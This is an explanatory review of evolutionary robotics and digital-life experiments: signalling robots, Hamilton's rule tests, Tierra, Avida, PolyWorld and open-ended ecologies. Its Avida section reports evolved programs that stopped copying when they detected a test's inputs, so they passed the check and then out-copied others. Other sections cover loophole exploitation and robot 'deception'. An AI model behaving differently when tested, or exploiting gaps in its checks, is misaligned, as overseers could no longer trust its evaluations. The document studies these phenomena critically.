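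Next they let the genes control the light. The index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, compared with 25% for each by chance. More robots crowded around the food, and those that kept their lights off there now had an advantage. The robots flashed less, especially near the food, and by generation 46 the light revealed much less about where the food was. But the index never reached zero, and the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light after 500 generations.

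Mitri and colleagues explain this as a feedback. Lighting up at the food hurts a robot only if other robots respond. As the light becomes less informative, robots evolve to respond to it less, so lighting up does less harm to the robot that does it. Eventually selection against signalling is so weak that new mutations restore it as fast as selection removes it. The amount of information in the light levelled off after about 50 to 100 generations, so signalling would probably have persisted even in a run much longer than 500 generations.

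The evidence for this feedback is reasonable but not overwhelming. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation requires, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, signalling near the food fell by a third, which supports the role of mutation. The light remained just as informative, however, because the robots also became better at reaching the food, and the larger number gathered there offset the drop in signalling.

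Weak selection also allowed the robots' behaviour to vary. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light. Mitri told Zyga (2009), in *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution*, that evolution doesn't necessarily lead to an optimal solution, which here would have been to hide the food completely.

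### Did the robots learn to lie?

Popular Science (2009) reported that the robots "learned to lie to each other" to hoard food. No individual robot learned anything, since its network was fixed for life. Whether the robots evolved to lie depends on what counts as lying. A robot that stays dark at the food gives less information, while one that lights up where there is no food and draws others there sends a false signal. An ordinary lie also requires an intention to mislead, and nothing in either experiment suggests that a network with three outputs represented what other robots would believe.

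The 2009 experiment is good evidence that the robots evolved to give less information. Mitri and colleagues tracked the fall in signalling near food and compared these robots with others that flashed at random. Yong (2009) describes this concealment accurately, despite the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

The case for a false signal rests mainly on the 2007 experiment, in which unrelated robots lit up away from the food and others were attracted to the light. Floreano and colleagues called this "deceptive". Mitri's thesis calls a signal deceptive if the receivers do worse than they would have done without perceiving it. The 4.7% loss seems to meet that definition, but the thesis reports the same result without using the word. This may be because, in the follow-up experiment, the light was still weakly associated with the food, where many robots gathered, and the robots that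 scored best were slightly attracted to it, so following it was not a mistake on average.

That doesn't explain the loss of performance. Mitri attributes it to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored almost nothing, but they account for less than half of it. If 2.3% of a population score 0.01 instead of 0.29, the average falls by only about 2.2%. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) also reports that unrelated robots that could see blue light did worse than robots blind to it. Concealment can't explain this, because blind robots get no information from the light anyway. So the light did some harm, though the experiments don't show that it did so by leading robots to the wrong place.

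Abrams's *Discover* article, *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, went further, describing "cheater" robots that signalled poison as food and heroes that "signaled danger and died to save other robots". The first claim has some basis, because the unrelated robots did light up more near poison than near food, though they could have evolved this pattern just by going dark at the food. The second doesn't fit the experiment, because none of the robots died, and those at the poison lost points for being there, with no extra penalty for lighting up. Floreano did tell Abrams that he had never expected robots to warn others of danger this way, which makes the warnings one of the better candidates for unintended behaviour.

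Each colony had an arena to itself, so the robots could not have learned to trick "outsiders", as MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) said they did. Their signalling depended on how closely related the members of a colony were. In the 2010 experiment, Mitri and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness, from groups of eight unrelated robots to groups of eight clones. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their light pointed to the food and the more points they scored. Among robots blind to blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to the score, so the benefit came from the signals.

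The amount of signalling did not reliably indicate how honest the signals were. The populations that flashed most scored highest among clones but lowest among unrelated robots.

### Sharing food and Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a standard explanation for why relatedness matters. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping should spread when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the others and *r* is their relatedness to the helper. A gene can gain from an act that harms its carrier if enough of the benefit goes to other carriers. Field biologists can rarely test the rule exactly, because they can't measure the costs and benefits of helping well enough.

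Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, could set all three quantities in Hamilton's rule. Eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall, and one output of each robot's network determined whether the robot kept or shared an item. A robot that kept the item received *c* points. If it shared, it received nothing and the other seven split *b* points equally. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by mixing clones. For example, a group of seven clones and one stranger has an average relatedness of 0.75.

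Suppose a food item is worth one point to a robot that keeps it and four points in total to the others if it is shared. At a relatedness of 0.75, the sharer loses one point but its clones gain an average of three, so sharing should evolve. If relatedness is 0.25 and the shared item is worth only one and a third points in total, clones gain an average of a third of a point, and robots should keep their food.

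Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. After 500 generations, sharing was common wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare wherever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their items, as they had at the start, and the populations varied much more. The rule predicts this, because neither choice then has an advantage and the level of sharing drifts at random.

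The match is impressive because derivations of the rule often assume that genes have small, separate effects, which these genes did not have. In one set of tests, about 40% of single mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter, and a mutation's effect often depended on another gene. But Waibel and colleagues fixed the points so that the value of sharing never depended on how many others shared. In nature it often does, and the experiment does not show how well the simple rule works in those cases.

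The same kind of network evolved to share or to hoard depending on the make-up of the group. The robots didn't need to care about their relatives to share with them, and they couldn't tell clones from strangers or remember earlier encounters. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast in pairs of simulated robots. Robots paired with clones evolved to help, while those with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance.

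*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) points out that such experiments model artificial selection, as practised by animal breeders, rather than natural selection. This is clearest in the Lausanne colonies, where the experimenters chose what earned points and bred from the robots that scored well. In the Cyber Rodent colony, an individual had offspring only if it stayed charged and found a mate, though the experimenters still fixed the population size and lifespan.

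## Digital organisms: Tierra, Avida and PolyWorld

In the Lausanne and Cyber Rodent colonies, software outside the robots copied their genes into the next generation. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted creatures that copied themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that when a simulator does the copying, its designer must also decide in advance how selection will work.

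Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer whose organisms are short programs. A program needs processor time to run and free memory to copy itself into. Ray treated processor time as energy and memory as space. He did not score the programs with a fitness function or give them a task.

### How programs live and die in Tierra

In most runs the memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself:

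1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a block of free memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies one instruction at a time into the new block.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own. The parent then goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later copy takes 813. After roughly 400,000 steps, the soup contains about 375 programs and is 80% full.

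The simulated computer gives each program a short slice of processor time in turn. Ray could make every slice the same length, which favoured short programs because they took less time to copy. He could also make each slice proportional to the program's size, so that neither short nor long programs had an advantage.

When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and rise as the reaper removes those above them. A program moves up a place when one of its instructions fails, and can move down a place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. The reaper therefore removes mostly old and faulty programs. Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that without the reaper the programs "would live forever" and leave no room for new ones.

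A program's place in the queue is the closest thing in Tierra to a viability variable, but none of the 32 instructions lets a program read it, so a program can't detect that it is about to die and respond. The survival drive exists only at the level of the population, where programs that copy themselves before the reaper deletes them leave descendants.

Evolution also needs variation, so the system flipped about one random bit for every 10,000 steps and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Almost any such change would break a program in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes. Over several days, an automatic archive collected over 29,000 different programs that could reproduce.

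### Parasites and their hosts

Programs in Tierra find places in memory by pattern instead of by address. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the marker 1100. To call it, a program gives the opposite pattern, 0011, and the system searches outwards for the nearest match, within a limit that is usually 200 to 400 instructions. The search can end inside another program. Each program can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run any program's code.

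Parasites arose from these rules through a mutation. Flipping one bit can change the copying routine's marker from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45 into its offspring, leaving out the copying routine.

The offspring can't reproduce alone. But if an ancestor is close enough, the offspring's call finds the ancestor's copying routine, and the offspring runs that routine with its own processor time. The ancestor, as host, loses no processor time, but it has to compete for space with a program that reproduces faster. The routine takes about ten steps to copy one instruction, so copying 45 instructions instead of 80 takes around 350 fewer steps.

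Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps. They couldn't take over completely, because when hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Other kinds of program followed over about a billion steps:

| Program | Length | How it reproduces |
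|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Can live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and also uses parasites' processor time |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when next to a similar program |
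| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures processor time |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine continues into the hyper-parasite's reproduction code instead of returning control to the parasite. That code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

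This drove the parasites to extinction and left a soup of closely related programs. Ray thought the close relationship allowed cooperation to evolve, much as it did among the food-sharing robots in Lausanne. A social program jumps to the last few instructions of the program before it in memory, and execution then runs on into its own beginning. This saves instructions but fails without a suitable neighbour. A cheater between the two intercepts the jump and gets its own code copied instead.

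The evidence for these interactions is strong because Ray could read every instruction and test programs against each other. When he put the 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out, but with the ancestor it survived indefinitely. This showed that the hosts were resistant, though Ray didn't explain how the resistance worked. He also didn't report how many runs went through the whole sequence from parasites to cheaters, so it is unclear how typical that sequence was.

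Ray also tested whether parasites affected the variety of hosts. He put hosts of 20 lengths in one soup, with no mutation, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. He describes only one run of each kind.

### Shorter programs and extra processor time

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray measured how much more efficient the programs became when short ones had the advantage. The shortest program had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions.

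After a run of 15 billion steps, one program had only 36 instructions but a more intricate copying routine than the ancestor's. It copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, which saved time on checking and jumping back. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling. The program needed six steps to copy each instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

The program also doubled its length measurement before requesting memory, so it claimed 72 spaces when it needed 36. In that run, the system set each program's slice of processor time equal to the size of its memory block. The program therefore received twice the processor time its real length would have earned, but left half its memory unused. This is an energy loophole, because Tierra treats processor time as energy. Size-proportional slices should make length irrelevant, but the system based them on the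 size of the memory block instead of the program's real length.

In other long runs with size-proportional slices, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then grew to between 400 and 800 instructions within another one or two million steps. Longer programs suffer more copying errors. If one bit flips for every 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 80 instructions has about an 8% chance of an error in each copy, while one of 1,000 instructions has about a 63% chance. Two communities died out soon after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and Ray suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

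### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Avida, a later system of the same general kind, also starts with a hand-written ancestor, but programs that perform calculations get extra processor time and so copy themselves faster. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University recalls its best-known surprise in Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

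Ofria was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. They could adapt by performing more calculations, which sped up their copying, or by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. To study the second effect alone, he tried to stop the programs from copying faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

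Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The test deleted only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so a mutant could pass by not copying itself during the test and then copy itself quickly in the main population.

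He then used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because the programs now performed the calculations only some of the time. If a mutant performs a speed-up calculation with probability *p*, it has a 1 − *p* chance of looking slow in the test. At *p* = ½, half of these mutants pass the test and can then benefit from the calculation in the main environment. Their descendants face the test again only if they mutate.

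Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment itself, rather than in a separate environment, and removing any program that would have out-copied its ancestors. A program could no longer pass by behaving differently in a test, because the system now measured the behaviour that determined how many descendants it left.

Lehman and colleagues compare the programs to animals playing dead in front of a predator, but no program needed to represent the test or want to pass it. Mutation produced programs that responded differently to inputs, and the test removed those that copied themselves quickly during it.

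The anecdote is a recollection, not a controlled study. It does not include copying rates, the number of runs or a comparison with a population that never faced the test. The mechanism is plausible, and each change to the test gives some support to Ofria's explanation, but the account does not show how quickly or how often the behaviour evolved.

In another Avida anecdote, whose mechanism is easier to check, reviewers noticed that one experiment had produced two groups of programs, one with about 50 instructions and the other with about twice as many. After copying each instruction, an Avida program normally checks whether it has reached its end. A mutation could add a second copy instruction to the loop, so that the program checked only after every two instructions. A program with 51 instructions would then check after the 50th and 52nd, miss the end, and continue until it had copied itself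 twice, for a total of 102 instructions.

### Where the anecdotes come from

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask researchers in digital evolution for stories, and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection and made the contributors co-authors. The stories involve flawed scoring rules, bugs in simulated physics and solutions that were better than the researchers had thought possible.

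Stories collected this way can show what is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. People whose experiments were uneventful had no reason to write in, and the organisers selected the most striking stories from those who did. Contributors also reported their own surprise, often years later. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that surprise is subjective and suggest a survey to measure how common it is.

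The strength of the evidence also varies from story to story. Some of the food-signalling robots in Lausanne reportedly lit up at the food but hid their light by driving behind it, and the collection's only source for this is a personal communication. Its account of Tierra's parasites is better supported, because Ray had published their code and tests. Ray had expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex interactions appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

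### PolyWorld

Programs in Tierra and Avida have no bodies. Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, built PolyWorld, whose creatures had to move around to find food and mates. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes a flat plain where food grows at random. Each creature has a neural network of up to about 200 units, which receives a strip of colour vision, the creature's energy level and a random number.

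Seven outputs of the network control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the field of view and the brightness of the creature's front. Genes determine the creature's body and the general layout of its network, and the connections then change with experience. The main rules are:

- Every action uses energy, including eating, and so does running the network. Bigger and stronger creatures use more.
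- A creature eats by standing on food with its eating output switched on.
- Two creatures mate if they overlap and both have their mating output switched on.
- A creature can attack any other that it overlaps. The damage increases with its size, strength and energy, and with how strongly it activates its fighting output.

Each creature has two energy stores, and eating fills both. An attack drains only the "health" store, and the creature dies when it is empty. Its body then becomes food worth whatever is left in the other store, so a creature killed in a fight can still provide a lot of energy.

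At the start of a PolyWorld run, random creatures often failed to reproduce, so the simulator kept the population going by creating new ones or breeding those that scored well for eating, mating, moving and living long. Once a population could sustain itself, the simulator stopped adding creatures and no longer used the score. Creatures then had descendants only if they stayed alive and mated.

### Joggers, edge runners and dervishes

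The first successful population, which Yaeger called the "frenetic joggers", ran straight ahead at full speed and always tried to eat and mate. Their world had plenty of food and no walls, and a creature that left one side reappeared on the other. They could therefore find enough food and mates by running straight, without responding to anything they saw.

In worlds enclosed by walls, "edge runners" evolved. They circled the edge, where they met other runners and found the remains of those that had died. According to *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's later page of video clips, one population evolved to run for most of their lives and then stop, which let them have three or four offspring with passing runners. They also bred fast enough to reach the simulator's population limit, which kept creatures with other habits from reproducing.

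Yaeger also made a world whose edges killed any creature that crossed them. Creatures called "dervishes" evolved there. They moved in circles, which kept them away from the edges but still covered enough ground to find food and mates. They lasted for about 1,000 generations, while waves of more and less fighting spread through the population. Yaeger compares these waves to tit-for-tat, a strategy in which each player copies the other's last move, but he bases this on watching the creatures' colours change.

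The creatures in later simulations were less uniform. Some ran from an attacker or fought back, and some slowed down at food. In one simulation, some circled their food or followed each other in small swarms. Yaeger had not built in any of these responses, although one of the project's goals was to produce complex behaviour.

All these reports are observations. Yaeger kept changing the program between simulations, didn't analyse the creatures' networks, and described only the simulations in which a population sustained itself. Many individuals showed each of the simpler behaviours, usually in several simulations, so the behaviours were real, but the explanations for them are less certain.

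### The indolent cannibals and their energy loophole

Yaeger tested an explanation for the population he called the "indolent cannibals". These creatures stayed close to their parents and offspring, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. For a while, this was the only kind of population he got.

They were most common in early simulations, where newborns started with a supply of energy that their parents didn't have to provide. Suppose a newborn gets 100 units of energy, mating costs each parent 5 units, and killing and eating the child costs 10. The child uses up 10 units before it dies, which leaves 90 as food. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the loophole could work:

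| | Newborn's energy is free | Parents provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy given to the child | 0 | −100 |
| Mating | −10 | −10 |
| Killing and eating the child | −10 | −10 |
| Food from the body | +90 | +90 |
| Parents' net gain | +70 | −30 |

Parents that eat their child gain a net 70 units of energy each time if the child's starting energy doesn't come from them, but lose a net 30 if it does.

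People usually retell this as a story of creatures that bred children for food. *Polyworld Movies* encourages that reading by saying that children became "an excellent energy source", although it adds that the creatures were really more like lazy maters. In a test described in his 1994 paper, Yaeger stopped the dead from leaving any food, and the clusters still appeared. He concluded that the clusters' main benefit was a ready supply of mates.

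Yaeger doesn't say whether newborns still received the free energy in that test. If they did, it could still have mattered. Suppose a creature that stays put uses one unit of energy per time step. A newborn with 100 units can then live for almost 100 steps without eating. If every pair has two children in that time, the population can replace itself indefinitely without food, because each child is born with another 100 units. Creatures that stay in a crowd of possible mates do well in such a world, whether or not they eat each other.

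This stops working when the children's energy has to come from their parents. A pair with 200 units between them might live for 20 steps and have two children. Living uses 40 units and mating uses 20, which leaves 140 units for four creatures, or 35 each. The next generation would have even less, so some of the creatures have to find food.

Yaeger made this change by requiring each parent to give a child some of its own energy, with a gene to set the share. According to the 1994 paper, the cannibal behaviour then appeared only in occasional flare-ups near the corners of the world, where creatures that moved badly tended to collect. *Polyworld Movies* says that clusters and moving swarms still appeared, but the static cannibal populations never returned. The two accounts differ slightly about what remained, but in both, the change greatly reduced the behaviour.

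Energy loopholes also occur in simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues describe swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s, some of which twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator calculated fast movements inaccurately, and the errors added up to a push that sent the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. They gained this energy of motion without eating anything.

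### Survival or the rules around it

In all three systems, selection favoured whatever left more descendants. This explains why faster copying and easier mating spread, but not why one population ran along walls and another turned in circles. Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on a particular rule of the simulation by changing only that rule, keeping death and reproduction as they are, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

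The cannibals mostly fail this test, since they nearly vanished when parents had to give some of their own energy to their children. The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's test also depended on a rule, because changing the inputs altered their behavior and removing the separate test ended it. The behavior of PolyWorld's other populations seems to have depended on how the edges of their worlds worked. Joggers evolved where the edges wrapped around, edge runners where there were walls, and dervishes where the edges killed. But other parts of the program also changed between those simulations, so this comparison is only suggestive.

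The parasites Ray describes in Tierra couldn't have reproduced without running other programs' code. The obvious test would be to prevent programs from doing this, but Ray doesn't report trying it. The rule for dividing processor time also mattered, because equal slices favoured short programs and omitting the copying routine quickly made a program shorter.

The survival drive and the gaps in the rules both contributed to the damage. Programs evolve to evade a test that deletes fast copiers only if fast copying is an advantage, and energy that creatures can get without using any shapes a population only if energy limits how many descendants they leave. Selection consistently favored exploiting any gap in the rules. The designers could have fixed any one gap in advance, but they found most of them only after a population had exploited them.

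Ray emphasises the other creatures as another cause. He saw the early programs as adapting to the processor and memory, and the later ones as adapting mainly to each other. For example, a hyper-parasite has an advantage over an ordinary host only if there are parasites. Parasites were not part of the rules, and a designer who understood every rule would still have had trouble predicting what would evolve in response to them.

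Very little of this behavior looks like fear of death. The clearest cases are the PolyWorld creatures that ran from attackers and the dervishes that kept away from deadly edges. The edge runners that stopped late in life did so to mate. A program in Tierra delays its removal only by avoiding errors.

### Self-copying without a hand-written ancestor

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program, and Avida also began with one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying would appear without such a program at the start. They started with a soup of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a simple language with ten instructions. All other byte values do nothing when run.

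The computer repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result for a limited time, splits it and puts both halves back. A running program can overwrite itself and its partner. If it copies itself over its partner, it has reproduced and the partner has in effect died. There is no fitness function, energy or reaper, and the number of programs never changes.

To detect a takeover, the group measured how much of the soup consisted of repeated patterns:

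*h* = *H* − *C*/*n*

*H* is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, *C* is the compressed size of the soup in bits, and *n* is the number of bytes. For random bytes, *H* and *C*/*n* are both about 8 bits, so *h* is close to zero. If one program has filled the soup with copies of itself, the soup compresses to a very small size, so *C*/*n* falls and *h* rises sharply.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. This could happen even with random mutation turned off, and the group concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. In one very small language, however, the group never saw a self-copying program arise, although such programs are possible.

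Members of the same Google team later revised part of this conclusion. A rise in *h* shows that a self-copying program has spread, but not when the first one appeared. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program through five rounds of copying with random partners and checks how many of its 64 bytes survive. With this they could compare the original method with simply trying random programs:

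| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, each byte with a 50% chance of being an instruction | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating one byte in 200, with new bytes drawn as in the row above | 1.9 million |

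The value 64 makes it easier for a program to copy each byte to the matching position in its partner, 64 places further on.

Random search was therefore faster than interaction only after people had chosen which bytes to favour. With all values equally likely, it was about six times slower. Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, since a program can only overwrite programs it interacts with. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from building longer strings out of previously copied pieces, self-copying programs still appeared but could no longer take over the soup.

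These experiments show that a designer has to build in little for selection by death and reproduction to begin. It is enough that programs copy themselves and can overwrite each other in a limited space, which then fills with the programs that copy themselves best.

Language models can now supply the variation as well. Ray had dismissed Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a shared memory, as a route to artificial life because he doubted that its programs could evolve. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model rewrites them. The process starts with one program, evolves a second that defeats it, and continues for further rounds. The winners tended to converge on a single general-purpose behavior, whereas Tierra's programs had split into hosts, parasites and cheaters. But programs in this experiment advance by winning fights that the researchers set up, while in Tierra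 a program could also survive by living off the winners.

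## Open-ended simulated ecologies with neural-network agents

Selection in Tierra and in PolyWorld's self-sustaining populations came only from survival and reproduction. Researchers who study open-endedness, the tendency of natural evolution to keep producing new and more complex forms, have since made this an explicit selection rule. Others have built faster simulations in which hundreds of small neural networks live, breed and die under that rule.

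### Survival as a threshold

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, describe natural evolution as a search with one constraint, "survive long enough to reproduce". Under this minimal criterion, an individual that barely survives long enough may reproduce just like one that exceeds the requirement by a wide margin. A fitness function instead favours the highest scorers, so the population tends to gather around whatever scores best at the moment. Merely adequate variants then disappear, even if their descendants might have become something new.

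The criterion for reproducing can be something other than survival. Brant and Stanley evolved mazes alongside neural networks that navigate them. According to *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a solver must solve at least one maze to reproduce, and at least one solver must solve a maze for that maze to reproduce. An impossible maze therefore leaves no descendants, and mazes can become harder only as the solvers improve. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes through them. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, says Stanley also capped the number of solvers that could reproduce by solving any one maze, which led to harder and more varied mazes. The cap works like a limited food supply, because solvers in a crowded maze do better by moving to another.

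A threshold for reproduction can be too strict or too lax. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) tested this in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, using Chromaria, a simulated world where a creature reproduces by settling on ground that matches its own colours. They varied how close the match had to be and counted how many of 216 colour groups the creatures reached in each run of 350,000 reproductions.

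| Match required | Runs | Colour groups reached (average) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour, but less order |
| None | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then stagnation |

Without a criterion for reproduction, creatures reproduced regardless of what they did, so selection no longer removed mutations that broke their ability to settle. By the end, none of them tried to settle. In the other runs, the share of creatures that settled successfully roughly doubled.

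The experimenters could adjust Chromaria's threshold directly. When the criterion is staying alive, its strictness depends on how much food there is, how much energy movement uses and how many others are eating, so it changes with the population. Competition for food also reintroduces some of the ranking that a minimal criterion is meant to avoid, since a creature that finds more food can live longer and reproduce more often.

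### A million steps without a reset

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a survival ecology simulated on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. It ran for a million steps without resets of the food or the population, which could grow to 1,000 agents. The agents received no reward. Each agent saw the surrounding 15 by 15 cells, and a small neural network with a memory determined whether it stayed put or moved one cell. The network's connections stayed fixed for life, and each offspring received a slightly mutated copy.

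Energy determined birth and death:

- An agent started with three units, the maximum, and lost 0.025 per step. Each piece of food restored one unit.
- If it kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produced an offspring in the same cell, and it could do so again later.
- It died after 200 steps without energy, or when it was more than 650 steps old.

Each newborn's three units of energy were apparently not taken from its parent, since the published rules mention no such deduction. Giving newborns energy this way had caused trouble in PolyWorld, but here a newborn that never ate ran out after 120 steps, 20 steps before it could reproduce, so every agent had to eat at least once to leave a descendant.

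Food spread from existing food. The chance that an empty cell next to food would fill in a given step was

*p* = 0.002*c* + 0.00005

where *c* rose from about 0.01 at the barren end of the map to 1 at the fertile end. A cell with no food beside it had only the second term. At the fertile end, an empty cell therefore refilled after about 490 steps on average if it had food next to it, and after 20,000 if it didn't. An agent that ate everything around it destroyed its own future supply.

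In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, food was plentiful at first and most agents moved constantly. After about 200,000 steps, when food had become scarcer, a second type of agent spread that stayed beside a patch of food and let it grow. The others crossed the map in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across. The two types coexisted for the rest of the run. Population and food also rose and fell in cycles, as Tierra's hosts and parasites did.

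To find out whether the foragers were really holding back, Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of the run and tested each one alone, with different amounts of food. They divided the test into periods of 20 steps and calculated

*G* = (periods in which the agent ate) / (periods in which it saw food)

For 9 of the 50 agents, *G* was significantly higher when food was scarce, meaning that they ate more readily then than when food was plentiful. An agent moving at random would show the opposite pattern, because it would bump into food more often where there was more of it. One or two of the nine results could have arisen by chance, since 50 tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average even if no agent adapted.

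When Hamon and colleagues allowed the agents to reproduce during the test, average consumption rose. They concluded that foragers become greedier when others are competing for the same food. That is plausible, but the average covered all 50 agents, not just the nine that had held back. Videos also show the groups slowing down again after the initial rush.

Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, even though Hamon and colleagues had tuned the settings to find a stable world. In the other surviving run, the agents stripped almost every patch, and most of them were travellers. The travellers could live on the food that appeared at random. About four pieces appeared per step across 80,000 bare cells, enough to replace the energy used by 160 agents.

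The evidence for lasting coexistence of travellers and foragers comes from one run out of five. Hamon and colleagues contrast this run with an earlier experiment, in which agents reproduced according to fitness and a single strategy took over. But the earlier agents also had simpler networks, so the comparison can't show that the minimal criterion made the difference.

### Parents that feed their young

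*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) used a similar world to test whether parents would evolve to give energy to their offspring. The world was a 100-by-100 grid with up to 2,500 agents. An agent could feed a neighbour it was facing, and could see which nearby agents were infants and which were its own offspring.

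| Event | Effect on energy |
|---|---|
| Being born | Starts with 65 units |
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Any action except idling | −1 |
| Eating a plant | +20, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Feeding a neighbour | −20 for the giver, +20 for the receiver |
| Reproducing (needs at least 85 units) | −30 |

A newborn starts with 65 units of energy but its parent loses only 30, so each birth adds 35 units to the world, nearly two plants' worth. Taylor-Davies and colleagues don't discuss this surplus. It doesn't lead to the cannibalism that PolyWorld's free energy made possible, because no action takes energy from another agent. A family also can't live on the surplus just by breeding quickly, because infants can't reproduce for their first 100 steps, and even one that idles throughout has only 55 units left by then. It needs at least two plants, or two feedings, to reach 85.

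The rules do seem to leave a different energy loophole, because they don't prevent an infant from feeding its parent. A newborn facing the right way could give its parent 20 units three times before running out, which would leave the parent with about 29 units more than it had before the birth. By repeating this, a parent could live without eating plants. Selection might even favour this, since the parent carries almost the same network as the infant. However, agents couldn't recognise their parents, so infants would have had difficulty directing food to them. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured how much of the feeding went to offspring but not how much went to parents, so it is unclear whether any population evolved this behaviour.

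The experiment tested Hamilton's rule. A parent and child are almost genetically identical, so feeding should spread if it helps the child more than it harms the parent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues made infancy harder in three ways: infants got less energy from each plant, often failed to eat, or often failed to move. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting and estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the lifespans of infants that received food with those of infants that didn't.

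In simulations where the estimated benefit was higher, agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured this favouritism as the share of feedings that went to offspring minus the share of encounters in which the agent was facing its offspring. They subtracted the second share because an infant that can hardly move stays near its parent and would receive more food even from a parent that fed everyone equally.

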